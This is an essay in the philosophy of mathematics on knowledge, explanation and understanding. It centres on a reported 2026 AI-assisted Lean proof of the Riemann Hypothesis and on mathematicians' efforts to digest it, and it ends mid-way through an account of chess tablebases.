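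The elementary and two-column proofs make the same argument, but their scores differ by 1.70, which means that judges would choose the elementary version in about 85 per cent of direct comparisons. This counts against a purely ontic account, because the judges seem to have considered the reader even though the instructions told them not to. The researchers suspect that the extra detail in the two-column version gets in the way of people who already know algebra.

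Philosophers have often called proofs by contradiction unexplanatory and pictures explanatory, but in this ranking the contradiction proof ranked well above the picture. With only one example of each, this shows that the generalisations have exceptions, not that they are usually wrong.

### The proof, the reader and the effect of length

The evidence suggests that whether a proof is explanatory depends on both the proof and the reader. An argument covers 16 numbers together or one at a time regardless of who reads it. But what needs explaining depends on what the reader has noticed, and whether they find the explanation depends on the presentation and on what they already know. A proof therefore explains a theorem to people with a certain background who are asking a certain question. Explanation is still more than a matter of taste, because a reader can want a proof to explain a theorem and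 find that it doesn't.

Length alone does not prevent a proof from explaining. Baker thinks the number of symbols in a proof has no particular connection with whether it fails to explain, but splitting a proof into more cases seems to make it less explanatory. The 16 divisions and the 98 sums are short and explain nothing. The huge proof of the triples theorem also gives no common reason for its cases. If a proof of that size gave one reason for all its cases, it could still explain the result to anyone who could identify that reason.

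That condition is hard to meet when a proof runs to millions of lines. The Riemann proof is a general argument, so it could still contain the reason the hypothesis is true, despite its length. But the files spell out every step, and if extra detail can obscure a few lines of school algebra, it can hide an idea far more thoroughly in 17 million lines. Removing the routine steps might reveal the main ideas, whereas compressing an exhaustive search only shortens the list of cases.

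## Whether knowledge requires explanation

Until someone finds the main ideas in those 17 million lines, nobody can explain why the Riemann Hypothesis is true. On the strong view that knowledge requires explanation, nobody yet knows that it is true either. This view goes back to Plato and Aristotle, although Aristotle also described a kind of knowledge that doesn't require explanation.

### Plato and Aristotle on knowing why

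In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates compares two guides to the town of Larissa. One knows the road, while the other has never travelled it but has a correct opinion about which road it is. Both get people to Larissa, so Meno wonders why anyone values knowledge more than correct opinion. Socrates answers by comparing true beliefs to the statues of the legendary sculptor Daedalus, which ran away unless someone tied them down. He says true beliefs also escape, and have little value until someone ties them down with "an account of the reason why", in the translation used by MIT OpenCourseWare. They then become knowledge and stay in place.

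Aristotle holds in *Posterior Analytics* that we think we have scientific knowledge of something when we know its cause. Elsewhere in the work he adds that we must also know it could not be otherwise. His notion of a cause is wider than the modern one and covers what a thing is, what makes it follow necessarily, what produced it and what it is for, so mathematical facts can have causes. By this standard, someone who has multiplied out Cole's factors has no scientific knowledge that 2^67 − 1 is composite.

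But Aristotle also distinguishes knowledge of a fact from knowledge of the "reasoned fact", which includes why it is so. His example is that planets, unlike stars, do not twinkle. Someone can infer from this that the planets are near, since whatever does not twinkle is near. The argument establishes that they are near but doesn't explain why, because their nearness is the cause of their not twinkling. An argument that explains why they don't twinkle has to start from their nearness. Aristotle also remarks that doctors know that round wounds heal more slowly, whereas geometers know why.

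Aristotle's doctor therefore has knowledge without an explanation. *Posterior Analytics*, a set of University of Washington course notes, explains that an *episteme* is a structured body of scientific knowledge and that Greek had other verbs also translated as "know". Aristotle was mainly interested in the higher types of knowledge, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle*. His demand for causes applies only to people who have mastered a science.

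### The argument and three test cases

As a claim about knowledge in general, the strong view needs an argument like this:

1. A true belief is knowledge only if something ties it down, so that the person does not hold it by luck or lose it at the first challenge.
2. Only a grasp of why the thing is so can tie a belief down.
3. Nobody grasps why a checked but unexplained result holds.
4. Therefore nobody knows such a result.

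Only the second premise is disputed. The example of the travellers who mistook a mirage for water shows why something like the first is needed, and the third is true by definition.

In 1999 the philosopher Yehuda Rav imagined an oracle that could tell mathematicians whether any statement was true. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, report that he thought it would doom mathematics. Rav was interested in what mathematicians would lose, but his oracle also tests the second premise. Suppose it is always right and never gives reasons. Someone consulting it for the first time has no good grounds to believe it, but someone who has seen it answer thousands of questions correctly, including hard ones that people settled only later, has excellent grounds to believe its next answer to a similar question. It would be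 odd to deny that this person knows the answer, since the belief is true, it is not a lucky guess, and the person can always ask again.

Mathematicians already use something like a modest oracle to find large primes. The Miller–Rabin test uses a randomly chosen number in a calculation on the number being tested. If the tested number is odd and composite, at least three quarters of the possible choices will show that it is composite. The probability that such a number passes 50 independent rounds is therefore at most 1/4^50, or less than one in 10^30. Passing does not explain why a number is prime, and mathematicians do not count it as a proof.

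In *Proofs, Reliable Processes, and Justification in Mathematics*, Hamami (2020) considers why mathematicians accept only proof when other reliable methods exist and human provers make mistakes. Kenny Easwaran suggests that a proof must be "transferable", meaning that an expert can become convinced just by considering its steps. A record of 50 rounds of a randomized primality test fails this condition, because a reader has to trust that the tester chose the numbers at random and did not pick ones that would let a composite number pass. This is a good reason not to call the record a proof, but the person who ran the test still has excellent grounds to believe that the number is prime.

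De Toffoli (2021), in *Groundwork for a Fallibilist Account of Mathematics*, imagines a mathematician, Gianna, who gets her beliefs from an extremely reliable but fallible oracle. Nobody can look into the oracle, and Gianna can give no arguments for her beliefs. De Toffoli grants that the beliefs may be justified, but denies that they are "mathematically justified", which requires an argument that Gianna could present and defend. De Toffoli objects that nobody could detect and correct Gianna's errors.

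That is a serious defect in any source that is sometimes wrong, and nobody could be certain that a real oracle was always right. But it is a different defect from the lack of an explanation. The Lean team found and fixed faults in the kernel without needing to understand any of the proofs the kernel had accepted. If a step in Alpöge's files had been invalid, a checker could have identified it. People can therefore look for errors in the Riemann proof in a way they can't with Gianna's mechanism.

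Most people who believe the Riemann Hypothesis have to rely on testimony. De Toffoli accepts that testimony can give someone mathematical knowledge, but she points out that some beliefs must rest on arguments, or the chain of trust would never begin. A defender of the strong view could add that most people know Fermat's Last Theorem only because experts who understood the proof vouched for it, and that in November 2026 no expert could do the same for the Riemann Hypothesis.

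But a chain of testimony can begin with anyone who has good grounds for the claim, even if they can't explain why it is true. Aristotle's doctor, having watched many round wounds heal, can report that they heal slowly, and Cole could report that his number was composite. For the Riemann Hypothesis, the chain begins with the people who examined the formal statement and ran the checkers. De Toffoli and Tanswell (2025), in *Trust in Mathematics*, distinguish trust in someone who claims to have proved a result from trust in the people who check it. Readers of the Riemann announcement need very little trust in whoever claims the proof, but they need a good deal of trust in the people who checked it, unless they run the checks themselves.

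The third case is a student who learns from a textbook that the volume of a cone is a third of its base area times its height, but never learns why. The student can use the formula to work out how much a conical tank holds, and most people would say the student knows it. A defender of the view that knowledge requires explanation might reply that this is knowledge only because somebody else, such as the textbook's author, understands the formula.

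The history of Dehn's lemma, a result about surfaces in three-dimensional spaces, counts against that reply. Max Dehn published an argument for it in 1910, and other mathematicians used the lemma to prove many further results. In 1929 Hellmuth Kneser found a significant gap in the argument, and nobody proved the lemma until 1957. A student who accepted the lemma from a textbook in 1920 would have had a justified belief that was true partly by luck, like the travellers' belief about water. The experts who accepted Dehn's argument presumably thought they understood why the lemma held. But both they and the student needed a correct argument, and the experts could not tell from their sense of understanding whether they had one.

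The second premise is therefore false. An account of the reasons can tie a belief down, but so can a certificate, a long record of success or a check that anyone can repeat. A defender of the strong view can still reserve the word "knowledge" for what Aristotle called scientific knowledge. That makes the view true by definition, but it no longer gives a reason to doubt a checked result. The remaining claim is that people want something more than knowledge.

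### What understanding adds to knowledge

In 2003 the philosopher Jonathan Kvanvig argued that understanding is different from knowledge and more valuable. In one of his examples, a person reads a book about the Comanche people's dominance of the southern plains of North America, can answer any question about it and sees how the facts fit together. If the book is accurate only by luck, Kvanvig thinks the reader does not know these facts but still understands them.

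Duncan Pritchard gives an example of knowledge without understanding. A parent correctly tells a young child that a house burned down because of faulty wiring. The child knows why the house burned down but does not understand why, having no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire. Pritchard regards understanding as an achievement, a success that people owe to their own abilities, and holds that achievements are worth having for their own sake. Knowledge can require much less of the person who gains it, as when a visitor asks a passer-by for directions.

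Alison Hills describes understanding why something is so as a set of abilities. People who understand can follow an explanation and give one in their own words. They can also draw the conclusion from the reasons, and do the same in similar cases. A student who has heard only that 2^15 − 1 is composite because 15 is composite can state a reason. But for Hills, a student who understands it could also work out the factors and adapt the method to 2^21 − 1.

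Paulina Sliwa and Kareem Khalifa think knowledge is enough to account for all this. For Sliwa, understanding why something is so is simply knowing why. For Khalifa, people understand something better as they learn more of the relevant explanations and how these fit together, and as their grasp comes closer to scientific knowledge. On this view, the child in Pritchard's example just knows too little, and will understand more after learning that damaged wires can overheat and set wood alight. Hills could object that the child might memorise those sentences too and still be unable to apply them. Her opponents could answer that a child who can only repeat the sentences does not know the reasons. That answer would make the ability to use reasons part of knowing them, and the remaining disagreement with Hills would be mostly about wording.

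Kvanvig's argument from luck is weaker in mathematics, because a reader who follows every step of a valid proof knows its conclusion even if the person who wrote it is unreliable. Pritchard's example applies better, because people can know a theorem, and even name a reason for it, without understanding it. Weatherall and Wolfson leave open whether mathematical understanding is an ability or reduces to knowledge, but the answer would affect what machines can give people. If Sliwa is right that it reduces to knowledge, a machine could pass on understanding by telling people the reasons, provided they came to know them. If Hills is right that it is an ability, people would also need to practise using those reasons.

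### What a reliable machine could supply

People value understanding partly because it carries over to new cases. Someone who follows the subtraction argument for Schur's problem can find a limit for six colours or for sixty. An oracle could make this ability unnecessary by answering each new question, and a machine that proves general theorems could cover infinitely many cases at once. Users of such systems would mainly need to state their questions exactly. The economist Filipe Campante asks what use knowledge is if humans can't understand it well enough to apply it, but he accepts that knowing something works may sometimes be enough. Experts would then be needed to test results rather than to follow the reasons behind them.

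Understanding also helps people notice mistakes. A student who knows why a cone has a third of the volume of the cylinder around it will not believe a book that misprints the fraction as a half. A kernel is far better than a human reader at finding an invalid step in a formal proof, but people still have to understand the statement being proved. Weatherall and Wolfson quote the Russian geometer Yuri Manin, who thought mathematicians are more troubled by not knowing what an author wants to say than by not seeing whether it is correct.

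A machine that only gives answers helps much less when people need to decide what to ask next. Rav argued that new methods and concepts come from the search for proofs, which such a machine would make unnecessary. Weatherall and Wolfson describe how even a mistake by Henri Poincaré proved fruitful. He claimed that any three-dimensional space that passes a certain test for holes must be a three-dimensional sphere. He then discovered a space that passes the test but is not a sphere, and asked instead whether a space must be a sphere if every loop in it can shrink to a point. Work on this and related questions led to four Fields Medals and a million-dollar prize, though one mathematician declined both his medal and the prize. An answer-giving machine could have told Poincaré that his first claim was false, but that answer alone would not have given him the counterexample or the better question.

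Weatherall and Wolfson add that theorem-proving programs cannot have new ideas, a claim that is harder to defend now. In Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026), Alpöge says that Claude supplied key steps of the Riemann proof, including the length of a crucial chain of transformations. A system that can do this may also be able to suggest good questions, but people would still need to understand something of the ideas behind those questions to judge which were worth pursuing.

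Someone who understands a result also no longer depends on its source. People who get only bare answers from an oracle still depend on it, however reliable it is, and would be helpless if it broke down. A certificate makes its recipient partly independent. Cole's factors can be checked with only pencil and paper, while checking the Riemann proof doesn't require trusting Claude but does require computers and checking programs.

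Finally, many people value understanding for its own sake, and a machine cannot understand something on their behalf. The American topologist William Thurston, also quoted by Weatherall and Wolfson, observed that people new to computers might print out the first 10,000 primes and then realize that they wanted understanding rather than a list of answers. Adam Brown of Google DeepMind hopes that AI will become better than people at explaining proofs as well as finding them, according to Head Topics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ*. If it does, machines could help people gain the understanding they value, but people would still have to do the learning.

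### Whether a proof must be shareable

Critics of the Riemann proof can accept that people know the hypothesis is true and still deny that the files contain a proof. De Toffoli's 2021 definition of proof might support them. She defines a proof as a correct and shareable deductive argument from accepted premises to a mathematical conclusion. An argument is shareable if people with the right training could grasp its content and its apparent correctness from some presentation of it, even one that leaves out routine steps.

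An argument can count as a proof even if no single person grasps all of it. For example, the classification of finite simple groups needs many experts to check different parts. But some formal derivations are too long for any group of people to grasp, and De Toffoli does not count them as proofs. She also imagines extraterrestrials for whom Fermat's Last Theorem is an easy step from the axioms. Their reasoning could be valid and still not be shareable with us.

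Sharing an argument lets other people correct it. Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, and a few months later people checking his argument found a significant gap. He repaired it with Richard Taylor after a year of intense work. In De Toffoli's view, if Wiles had offered only an intuition that the theorem was true, nobody could have found a gap or repaired it.

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede (December 2026) argue that proofs are special because they give people reasons that do not rest on testimony. In principle, anyone can go through a proof themselves without trusting anybody else. For most of history, proving a new theorem also meant grasping the ideas that make it true. De Toffoli and Duede suggest that the flood of formal proofs from AI may lead mathematicians to rethink the ideal of formal proof. According to the article's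 introduction, their new definition requires a proof to be shareable, intelligible and a source of insight, and the AI proofs meet none of these conditions.

Not every proof has to give insight. Dividing each of the 16 calculator numbers by 37 proves that they are all divisible by 37, and the divisions are easy to share, even though they give no insight into why the result holds.

Shareability is a more plausible requirement, but it depends on what people *could* grasp, not on what they have grasped so far. In an interview recorded before the Riemann announcement and reported by Head Topics, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto distinguished proofs that are hard to understand because they are poorly explained from proofs too complex to read in a lifetime. The Riemann proof increasingly looks like the first kind. According to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge has said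 that his claim of a written proof of more than 250,000 pages was a joke, and that the code contains many unnecessary parts. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published versions of about 300,000 and 76,000 lines. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has drafted a 265-page account of the ideas, although it still lacks readable proofs of several intermediate results.

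If mathematicians complete such an account and it presents the same argument as the files, then the argument was shareable from the start. By De Toffoli's 2021 definition, it would already have been a proof when Alpöge released it, although nobody could read it in that form. The critics could fairly complain in November that nobody had shared the ideas, but it was too early to conclude that there was no proof.

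Others argue that proof has always aimed at formal correctness. On what philosophers call the Standard View, an ordinary proof justifies a theorem only if someone could, with enough work, turn it into a formal derivation. Jeremy Avigad holds that judging a proof correct amounts to judging that such a derivation exists. Jody Azzouni thinks this explains why mathematicians agree so widely about which proofs are correct. On this view, Alpöge's files contain in full the kind of derivation that most published proofs only indicate. De Toffoli agrees with Avigad that correct proofs can be formalised, so she disagrees with the Standard View only if it treats formal correctness as sufficient.

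Weatherall and Wolfson think the Standard View gets the relationship between formal systems and mathematical arguments backwards. Logicians designed formal systems to capture arguments that mathematicians already accepted, so a formal system is a theory of mathematical reasoning. Declaring an argument wrong because it does not fit the system would be like declaring Mercury's orbit wrong because it departs from the one Newton's theory predicts. They also say that mathematicians almost never settle disputes about an argument by formalising it.

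De Toffoli describes one important exception, the computer-assisted proof of the Kepler conjecture that Thomas Hales proposed in 1998. The conjecture is that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which grocers usually stack oranges. The twelve referees were only 99 per cent sure the proof was correct, and mathematicians fully accepted it only in 2017, after it was formalised. Such cases may become common now that AI systems can write formal proofs quickly.

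Weatherall and Wolfson are more convincing when they argue that mathematicians want more from a proof than correctness, since a correct proof can establish something trivial or teach nobody anything. But they go too far in saying that a proof no human can understand contributes nothing to mathematicians' work. The Riemann proof has already removed an assumption from many earlier results, and Weatherall and Wolfson themselves accept that just knowing a theorem is true can help mathematicians prove others.

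Convincing people of a result and explaining it used to be the same act, as Hindustan Times points out, because only someone who followed the reasoning could check it. Mathematicians rarely had to choose between correctness and shared understanding, so the history of mathematics cannot settle which of the two proof "really" aims at. Now the choice depends on what someone wants to do with a theorem. A mathematician who wanted to use the Riemann Hypothesis as a step in another proof would need only to know that it is true, but one who wanted to adapt its proof to functions it does not cover would need an argument that people can follow, or a machine that could do the adapting.

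## From a checked proof to an understood one

Somebody has to turn a checked proof into an argument people can follow, and many mathematicians regard this as the main part of their work. William Thurston argued for this view in his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*. He wrote, in a passage that The New Indian Express quotes, that mathematicians have no quota of theorems to meet and succeed if their work enables people to "understand and think more clearly and effectively about mathematics".

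In the essay, Thurston warns readers with the example of his early work on foliations, which divide a space into thin layers like the pages of a book. He quickly proved a series of theorems, but few people could learn his way of thinking from the papers. Within a few years mathematicians were leaving the field, although he thought it still had plenty of good problems. When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he spent much more time passing on the background others needed, and the subject grew.

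Once people know that a proof is correct, they reorganise it, simplify it and connect it with the rest of mathematics. Terence Tao calls this work "proof digestion".

### What digesting a proof involves

Suppose a program proves, for example, that the square of every odd number leaves remainder 1 when divided by 8. It sorts the odd numbers by their remainder when divided by 16, squares the eight possible remainders (1, 3, 5, ..., 15) and checks each square.

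The first job is to cut whatever the proof doesn't need. Remainders on division by 8 are enough here, so the proof needs only four squares, 1, 9, 25 and 49. A machine can do much of this cutting by removing a step and rerunning the checker to test whether the proof still passes.

The next step is to find the central idea. For an odd number n, n² − 1 equals (n − 1)(n + 1), the product of two consecutive even numbers. One of them is a multiple of 4 and the other is still even, so the product is a multiple of 8. This replaces the four cases with one argument and shows where the 8 comes from.

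It also helps to restate the idea in familiar terms. If n = 2k + 1, then n² − 1 is 4k(k + 1), which is eight times the sum 1 + 2 + … + k. From there, a reader can see how to find divisors of n² − 1 by looking at the numbers on either side of n, a method that is not apparent from the program's eight squares. The same method shows that if n is divisible by neither 2 nor 3, one of its neighbours is a multiple of 3, so n² − 1 is a multiple of 24.

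People who find a proof usually do some of this work along the way. Tao calls the knowledge that surrounds a proof a "penumbra", according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*. Authors know which approaches failed and which steps are only technical, and some of this gets into their papers. Readers of a machine's proof may have to reconstruct all of this knowledge.

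### How far readers have got with three AI proofs

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the standard equations for fluid flow can break down. About 10,000 AI agents had worked on it for 88 hours. OpenAI published a 166-page manuscript with Lean code, and because the code compiled, few mathematicians doubted the result. But two weeks later, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that they had learned little from it. Readers were still looking for the central idea. James Maynard said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that the paper does not explain which parts are important, which are routine or how its main idea feeds into the rest. He thought it could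 help the field after "some serious re-writing".

Experts made much faster progress with a 49-page proof that OpenAI released on 6 October. It concerns the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which says that the real parts of the zeta function's zeros never exceed some fixed number below 1. The full Riemann hypothesis makes that number 1/2, but a larger one would still be very useful. There are about 4 × 10^97 primes below 10^100, and the full hypothesis keeps the error in the standard estimate of that count to roughly 10^50. If the fixed number were 0.9, the error could be roughly 10^90, still a negligible share of the total. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that most consequences of the Riemann hypothesis follow from the weaker version.

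Mathematicians had long expected that such a proof would need new concepts, but Radziwiłł, Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology and other number theorists found none when they studied this one. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) quotes Dunn calling it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". He and Radziwiłł had pioneered some of the techniques, which is probably much of the reason they worked through the proof so quickly. A few weeks later, Superinteressante reports, Radziwiłł said he had summarised the argument in half a page. To summarise it that briefly, he had to know which steps mattered.

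Another result shows how restating a proof can clarify what an AI contributed. In August, Alpöge and a colleague, Furman, used Claude to show that slightly more than two thirds of the zeta function's zeros have real part 1/2, not counting the ones at −2, −4 and so on. The previous record was slightly more than 5/12. Ye gives a new proof based on two older papers in *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line* (2026). Both key tools had been available for more than two decades, and Ye asks whether someone could have combined them 26 years before Claude. If so, the new contribution was combining them.

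The full Riemann proof has been harder to understand. In a four-page note, Alpöge describes his argument as a descendant of one by Sergei Stepanov. thezvi quotes the note at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. In 1969 Stepanov proved a similar statement in a simpler setting, where the task is to limit how many solutions an equation can have. His method relies on repeated zeros. The polynomial (x − 1)³(x − 2)³, for instance, has degree 6 and two zeros, each repeated three times. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats, so if you can build one in which each of N solutions is a zero repeated m times, then N is at most d/m.

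Repeated zeros are usually detected by differentiating, so they have no obvious counterpart in the whole numbers. Alpöge instead uses a chain of theta lifts, which turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. He credits Claude with suggesting that, for a weighted count of the primes up to X, the chain should have length √X.

Number theorists could not make sense of this sketch, and one told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously. The shorter versions by Luke Sernau and his colleagues have given readers a better starting point. The shortest is reported to be 76,000 lines, down from 17 million, though Techno-Science notes that the lower figure leaves out comments and blank lines. The team made a longer version, of 300,000 lines, for readability.

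Michael Rubinstein's account divides the main argument into 15 steps. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes one of the argument's central ideas, which is to construct objects whose high divisibility conflicts with a limit on their size. In a simple case, a positive number below 1,000 cannot be a multiple of 1,000. The resemblance to Stepanov's argument is fairly clear, with divisibility in place of repeated zeros and size in place of degree.

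Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, published a shorter account, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (2026), on 2 December. She derives the hypothesis from an estimate about primes, but says explicitly that she does not derive one of the bounds needed. Readers can learn how the hypothesis would follow from that bound, but must look elsewhere for the reason the bound holds. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) therefore overstates what her six pages do when it reports that they finally make the heart of the proof accessible.

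Two much longer accounts, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, are meant to give the whole argument in ordinary mathematical language. AI systems wrote much of the text, and Root.cz reports that nobody has yet completed an independent human review of either account. Head Topics reports that Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London expects that mathematicians working together can get a readable version below 10,000 pages, and perhaps below 1,000.

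On 29 November Axiom Math, a company that develops AI for mathematics, announced that it had extended the method to the zeta functions of some larger number systems. Its formal proof assumes three results from the literature as axioms, and someone still has to confirm that these match the published theorems. If they do, the method has reached new cases before anyone has finished explaining the old one. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that in early December Maynard was still saying that no human fully understood the proof. By then mathematicians had an outline and a plausible central idea, which is more than NPR's interviewees had for Navier–Stokes in September but less than Radziwiłł and Dunn had for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis.

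### The dispute over releasing an unexplained proof

Brian Conrad of Stanford University said it was "frankly completely outrageous" for Alpöge to release a proof he did not fully understand. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes the remark from *The New York Times*. Andrew Granville of the Université de Montréal told *Nature* that Alpöge should have written an intelligible account before announcing the result, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

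The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which appeared in June 2026 and has thousands of signatories, supports their side. It objects to announcements that seek publicity "on market timelines", before other mathematicians can evaluate the work. It also suggests that mathematical organisations could require human descriptions of the central arguments that automated tools produce. Alpöge's announcement came in the week that Anthropic's shares began trading. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he called the timing "horrible" without saying why, and said a cynical reading of it was false.

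The Navier–Stokes announcement had already caused a similar quarrel. On 11 September, 25 Fields medallists published a statement criticising "misaligned goals" between AI companies and mathematicians. Maynard, who signed it, told NPR that the episode could have shown how well people and AI can work together, but had become a "scrappy, messy battle". OpenAI then set up an advisory group of mathematicians to help review and share its results, but said the group would not advise on the pace of OpenAI's own mathematical research.

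Alpöge says he released only the Lean code because he did not want to attach a "slop writeup" to this problem and did not think he could produce anything readable. In Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* he admits that the code is "full of garbage" and that he should have cleaned it up. He expects others to simplify the argument a great deal, and he intends to understand it and write it up properly himself.

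Frank Calegari defends the release with an image borrowed from Daniel Litt, who had imagined a library containing every proof. In Calegari's version, reported by Hindustan Times, Alpöge found the right volume and took it off the shelf. Alpöge did not claim to have written it in the traditional sense, so it would be unfair to expect him to explain it as an author would.

Later events mostly support Calegari. Within two weeks of the release, other people had shortened the code, drafted several accounts of the argument and announced an extension. Alpöge could hardly have done all this alone in the same time. But Rubinstein's 265-page draft is dated two days after the release, which suggests that Alpöge could have published a better description than his four-page note if he had waited a little and asked for help.

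A race to be first can make human proofs less readable too. Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, had worked without AI for almost 12 years on a different proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. Datta (2026) reports in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* that Alpöge's announcement led him to release his unfinished draft of more than 900 pages the same day. Masullo said the paper was not fit for submission. Tristan Buckmaster similarly told NPR that OpenAI's haste had forced him to publish his preliminary Navier–Stokes results.

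Masullo's draft has the opposite strengths and weaknesses to Alpöge's files. Masullo can explain what he was trying to do at each stage, but no machine has checked the draft, and it still has gaps. Conrad finds it credible, but he supervised Masullo's doctorate, so he is not a disinterested judge. An argument can also convince experts for years and still be incomplete, as happened with Dehn's lemma. If Masullo can finish his proof, mathematicians can compare two proofs of the same theorem, and they may learn more from the human one.

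In a remark that The New Indian Express presents as a comment on the Riemann proof, Tao said that mathematicians had learned almost nothing from it and compared the approach to "strip-mining the landscape". Thurston's experience with foliations shows how this kind of damage could happen. People may abandon a subject once someone has proved its famous results, even if much remains to be understood. So far the Riemann proof has instead drawn many people in, but it settled the most famous problem in mathematics. Few of the 377 results that OpenAI announced in October are likely to attract someone like Rubinstein.

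### Reading proofs and rewriting them for others

Litt originally used his library to argue against despair. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* describes a library that superintelligent AI systems have filled with every possible proof, so no human can ever produce a new one. Litt thinks mathematicians who found such a library would be thrilled and would start reading at once. He says his own job would not change, because "the job now is to try to understand things."

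This is persuasive as long as people can find something worth reading. A library of every proof would hold countless proofs of the same theorem, including Alpöge's 17-million-line version, the 76,000-line version and perhaps one that fits in a short paper. Readers would spend most of their effort looking for the version that explains the theorem, which is more or less what people digesting the Riemann proof are doing now. The library would also take away the pleasure of being first, which some mathematicians would miss more than Litt would.

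The French mathematician David Bessis is less comfortable with unreadable formal proofs. He accepts that knowing a theorem is true has some value even without understanding it, but he sees this as a stage on the way to something better. He thinks a proof can become a chain of nearly obvious steps once people have found the right concepts. He makes an exception for theorems like the four-colour theorem, which he suspects has no conceptual proof.

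Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University is associated with the idea of "canonisation", or building a result into the shared body of mathematics in a form that others can use. In an interview for a film that Head Topics summarises, he said that a huge AI proof would not satisfy him on its own and that he would ask how the AI had done it.

Mathlib is the natural shared library for formal proofs, but a machine's proof needs a lot of rewriting before it can be added. Anthropic says that its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem contains about 533,000 lemmas (smaller results that help to prove a larger one) that are local to the files that use them, and that the proof is "not yet in a form Mathlib would accept". Suppose 40 files each prove their own version of the same fact about remainders. The kernel accepts all 40, but a library needs one general version with a name that helps other people find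 it. Somebody has to notice that the 40 lemmas are instances of one fact, and noticing this is already a small piece of understanding. Readers of a tidy library can still miss the main idea of a proof, however, because the library's organisers choose lemmas for general use and not to explain one proof.

### Whether AI can explain its own proofs

The AI systems that write these proofs may also explain them to people. Adam Brown hopes they will, and has found that language models can explain things he did not know, even in areas where he is an expert. That is encouraging, but models can learn from the many explanations people have already written of established mathematics, and no one has yet written any for a proof that an AI has just found.

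The evidence from 2026 is mixed. OpenAI's AI drafted the Navier–Stokes manuscript that mathematicians found so hard to read. Alpöge based part of his note on a machine-written summary and warned that it "might make zero sense", and the experts who tried to read the note could not make sense of it. But Claude helped to produce the more readable version of the Riemann code, and Rubinstein wrote his account with help from Claude and two other AI systems. Rubinstein is a number theorist who could judge what the systems gave him, however, so his account does not show how well they would explain the proof on their own.

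A proof checker also can't verify explanations in ordinary language. It can confirm that a shortened Lean proof still works, but not that a sentence such as "the main idea is to play divisibility off against size" is accurate. Such a sentence could be misleading even if every line of code is valid. There is reason for caution, because Litt found in an earlier test of AI on research problems that the models sometimes overstated results from the literature or buried a crucial mistake in a tedious calculation. Newer models may do this less, but their explanations still need checking.

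Readers cannot rely on how clear an explanation feels. Quanta Magazine reports that Hexagon, a new server for mathematics papers, requires contributors to disclose how much of a paper they understand. The rule discourages people from passing off an AI's work as their own, but contributors can report only what they think they understand, and Frank Keil's helicopter experiments showed how wrong people can be about that.

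A better test asks readers to do something the explanation did not cover. Someone who has read about the squares of odd numbers could be asked which of those squares leave remainder 1 on division by 16. A reader who has only memorised the argument may be stuck, but one who understands it will look again at the neighbours of n and see that the remainder is 1 exactly when one of them is a multiple of 8, which is true for 7 and 9 but not for 3 and 5.

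Number theorists have a harder version of this test for the Riemann Hypothesis. In 1936 Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn described functions that share the zeta function's main symmetry but have zeros in the wrong places, so a correct proof must use some property that those functions lack. Anyone who claims to understand Alpöge's argument should be able to point to the step that fails for the Davenport-Heilbronn functions. Examiners could also insert a mistake into a written account and see whether readers find it, or remove a step and ask readers to rebuild it. Readers would have to work without an AI's help, since a good answer might otherwise reflect only the AI's abilities.

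## Perfect chess endgame play without reasons

Chess players have been trying to understand machine results for much longer than number theorists have, and they have an almost perfect way to test themselves. Anyone who claims to understand an endgame can play it out against a tablebase, which gives the exact value of every position. Players first tried this in the 1970s, and many of them did badly.

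### A table and a rule

The kind of answer a tablebase gives is easiest to see in a simpler game. Two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile of 100, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

You can find perfect play by starting from the end. A player who faces an empty pile has lost, because the opponent has just taken the last counter. A player who faces one, two or three counters can take them all and win. A player who faces four loses, since every move leaves the opponent one, two or three. A player who faces five, six or seven can leave four and win. Continuing this way gives a table of 100 entries, one for each size of pile, and anyone who looks up their moves in it will play perfectly.

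The rule "leave a multiple of four" replaces the table and explains it. Whatever your opponent takes, you can take enough to make four between you, so the pile drops from one multiple of four to the next until it reaches zero. Whoever moves first with 100 counters therefore loses against correct play. Someone who understands this can also handle cases the table doesn't cover. They can play with a billion counters, and can work out that if players could take up to four at a time, they should leave multiples of five.

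### How retrograde analysis works

Chess programs fill in their tables backwards too, by a method called retrograde analysis. Friedel (2018), in *How God plays chess*, retells the explanation he heard from Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Laboratories who built some of the first tables. The program goes through these steps:

1. List every legal position with the chosen pieces, noting whose turn it is.
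2. Mark with a 0 every position in which the player to move is in checkmate.
3. Mark with a 1 every position from which the player to move can reach a 0.
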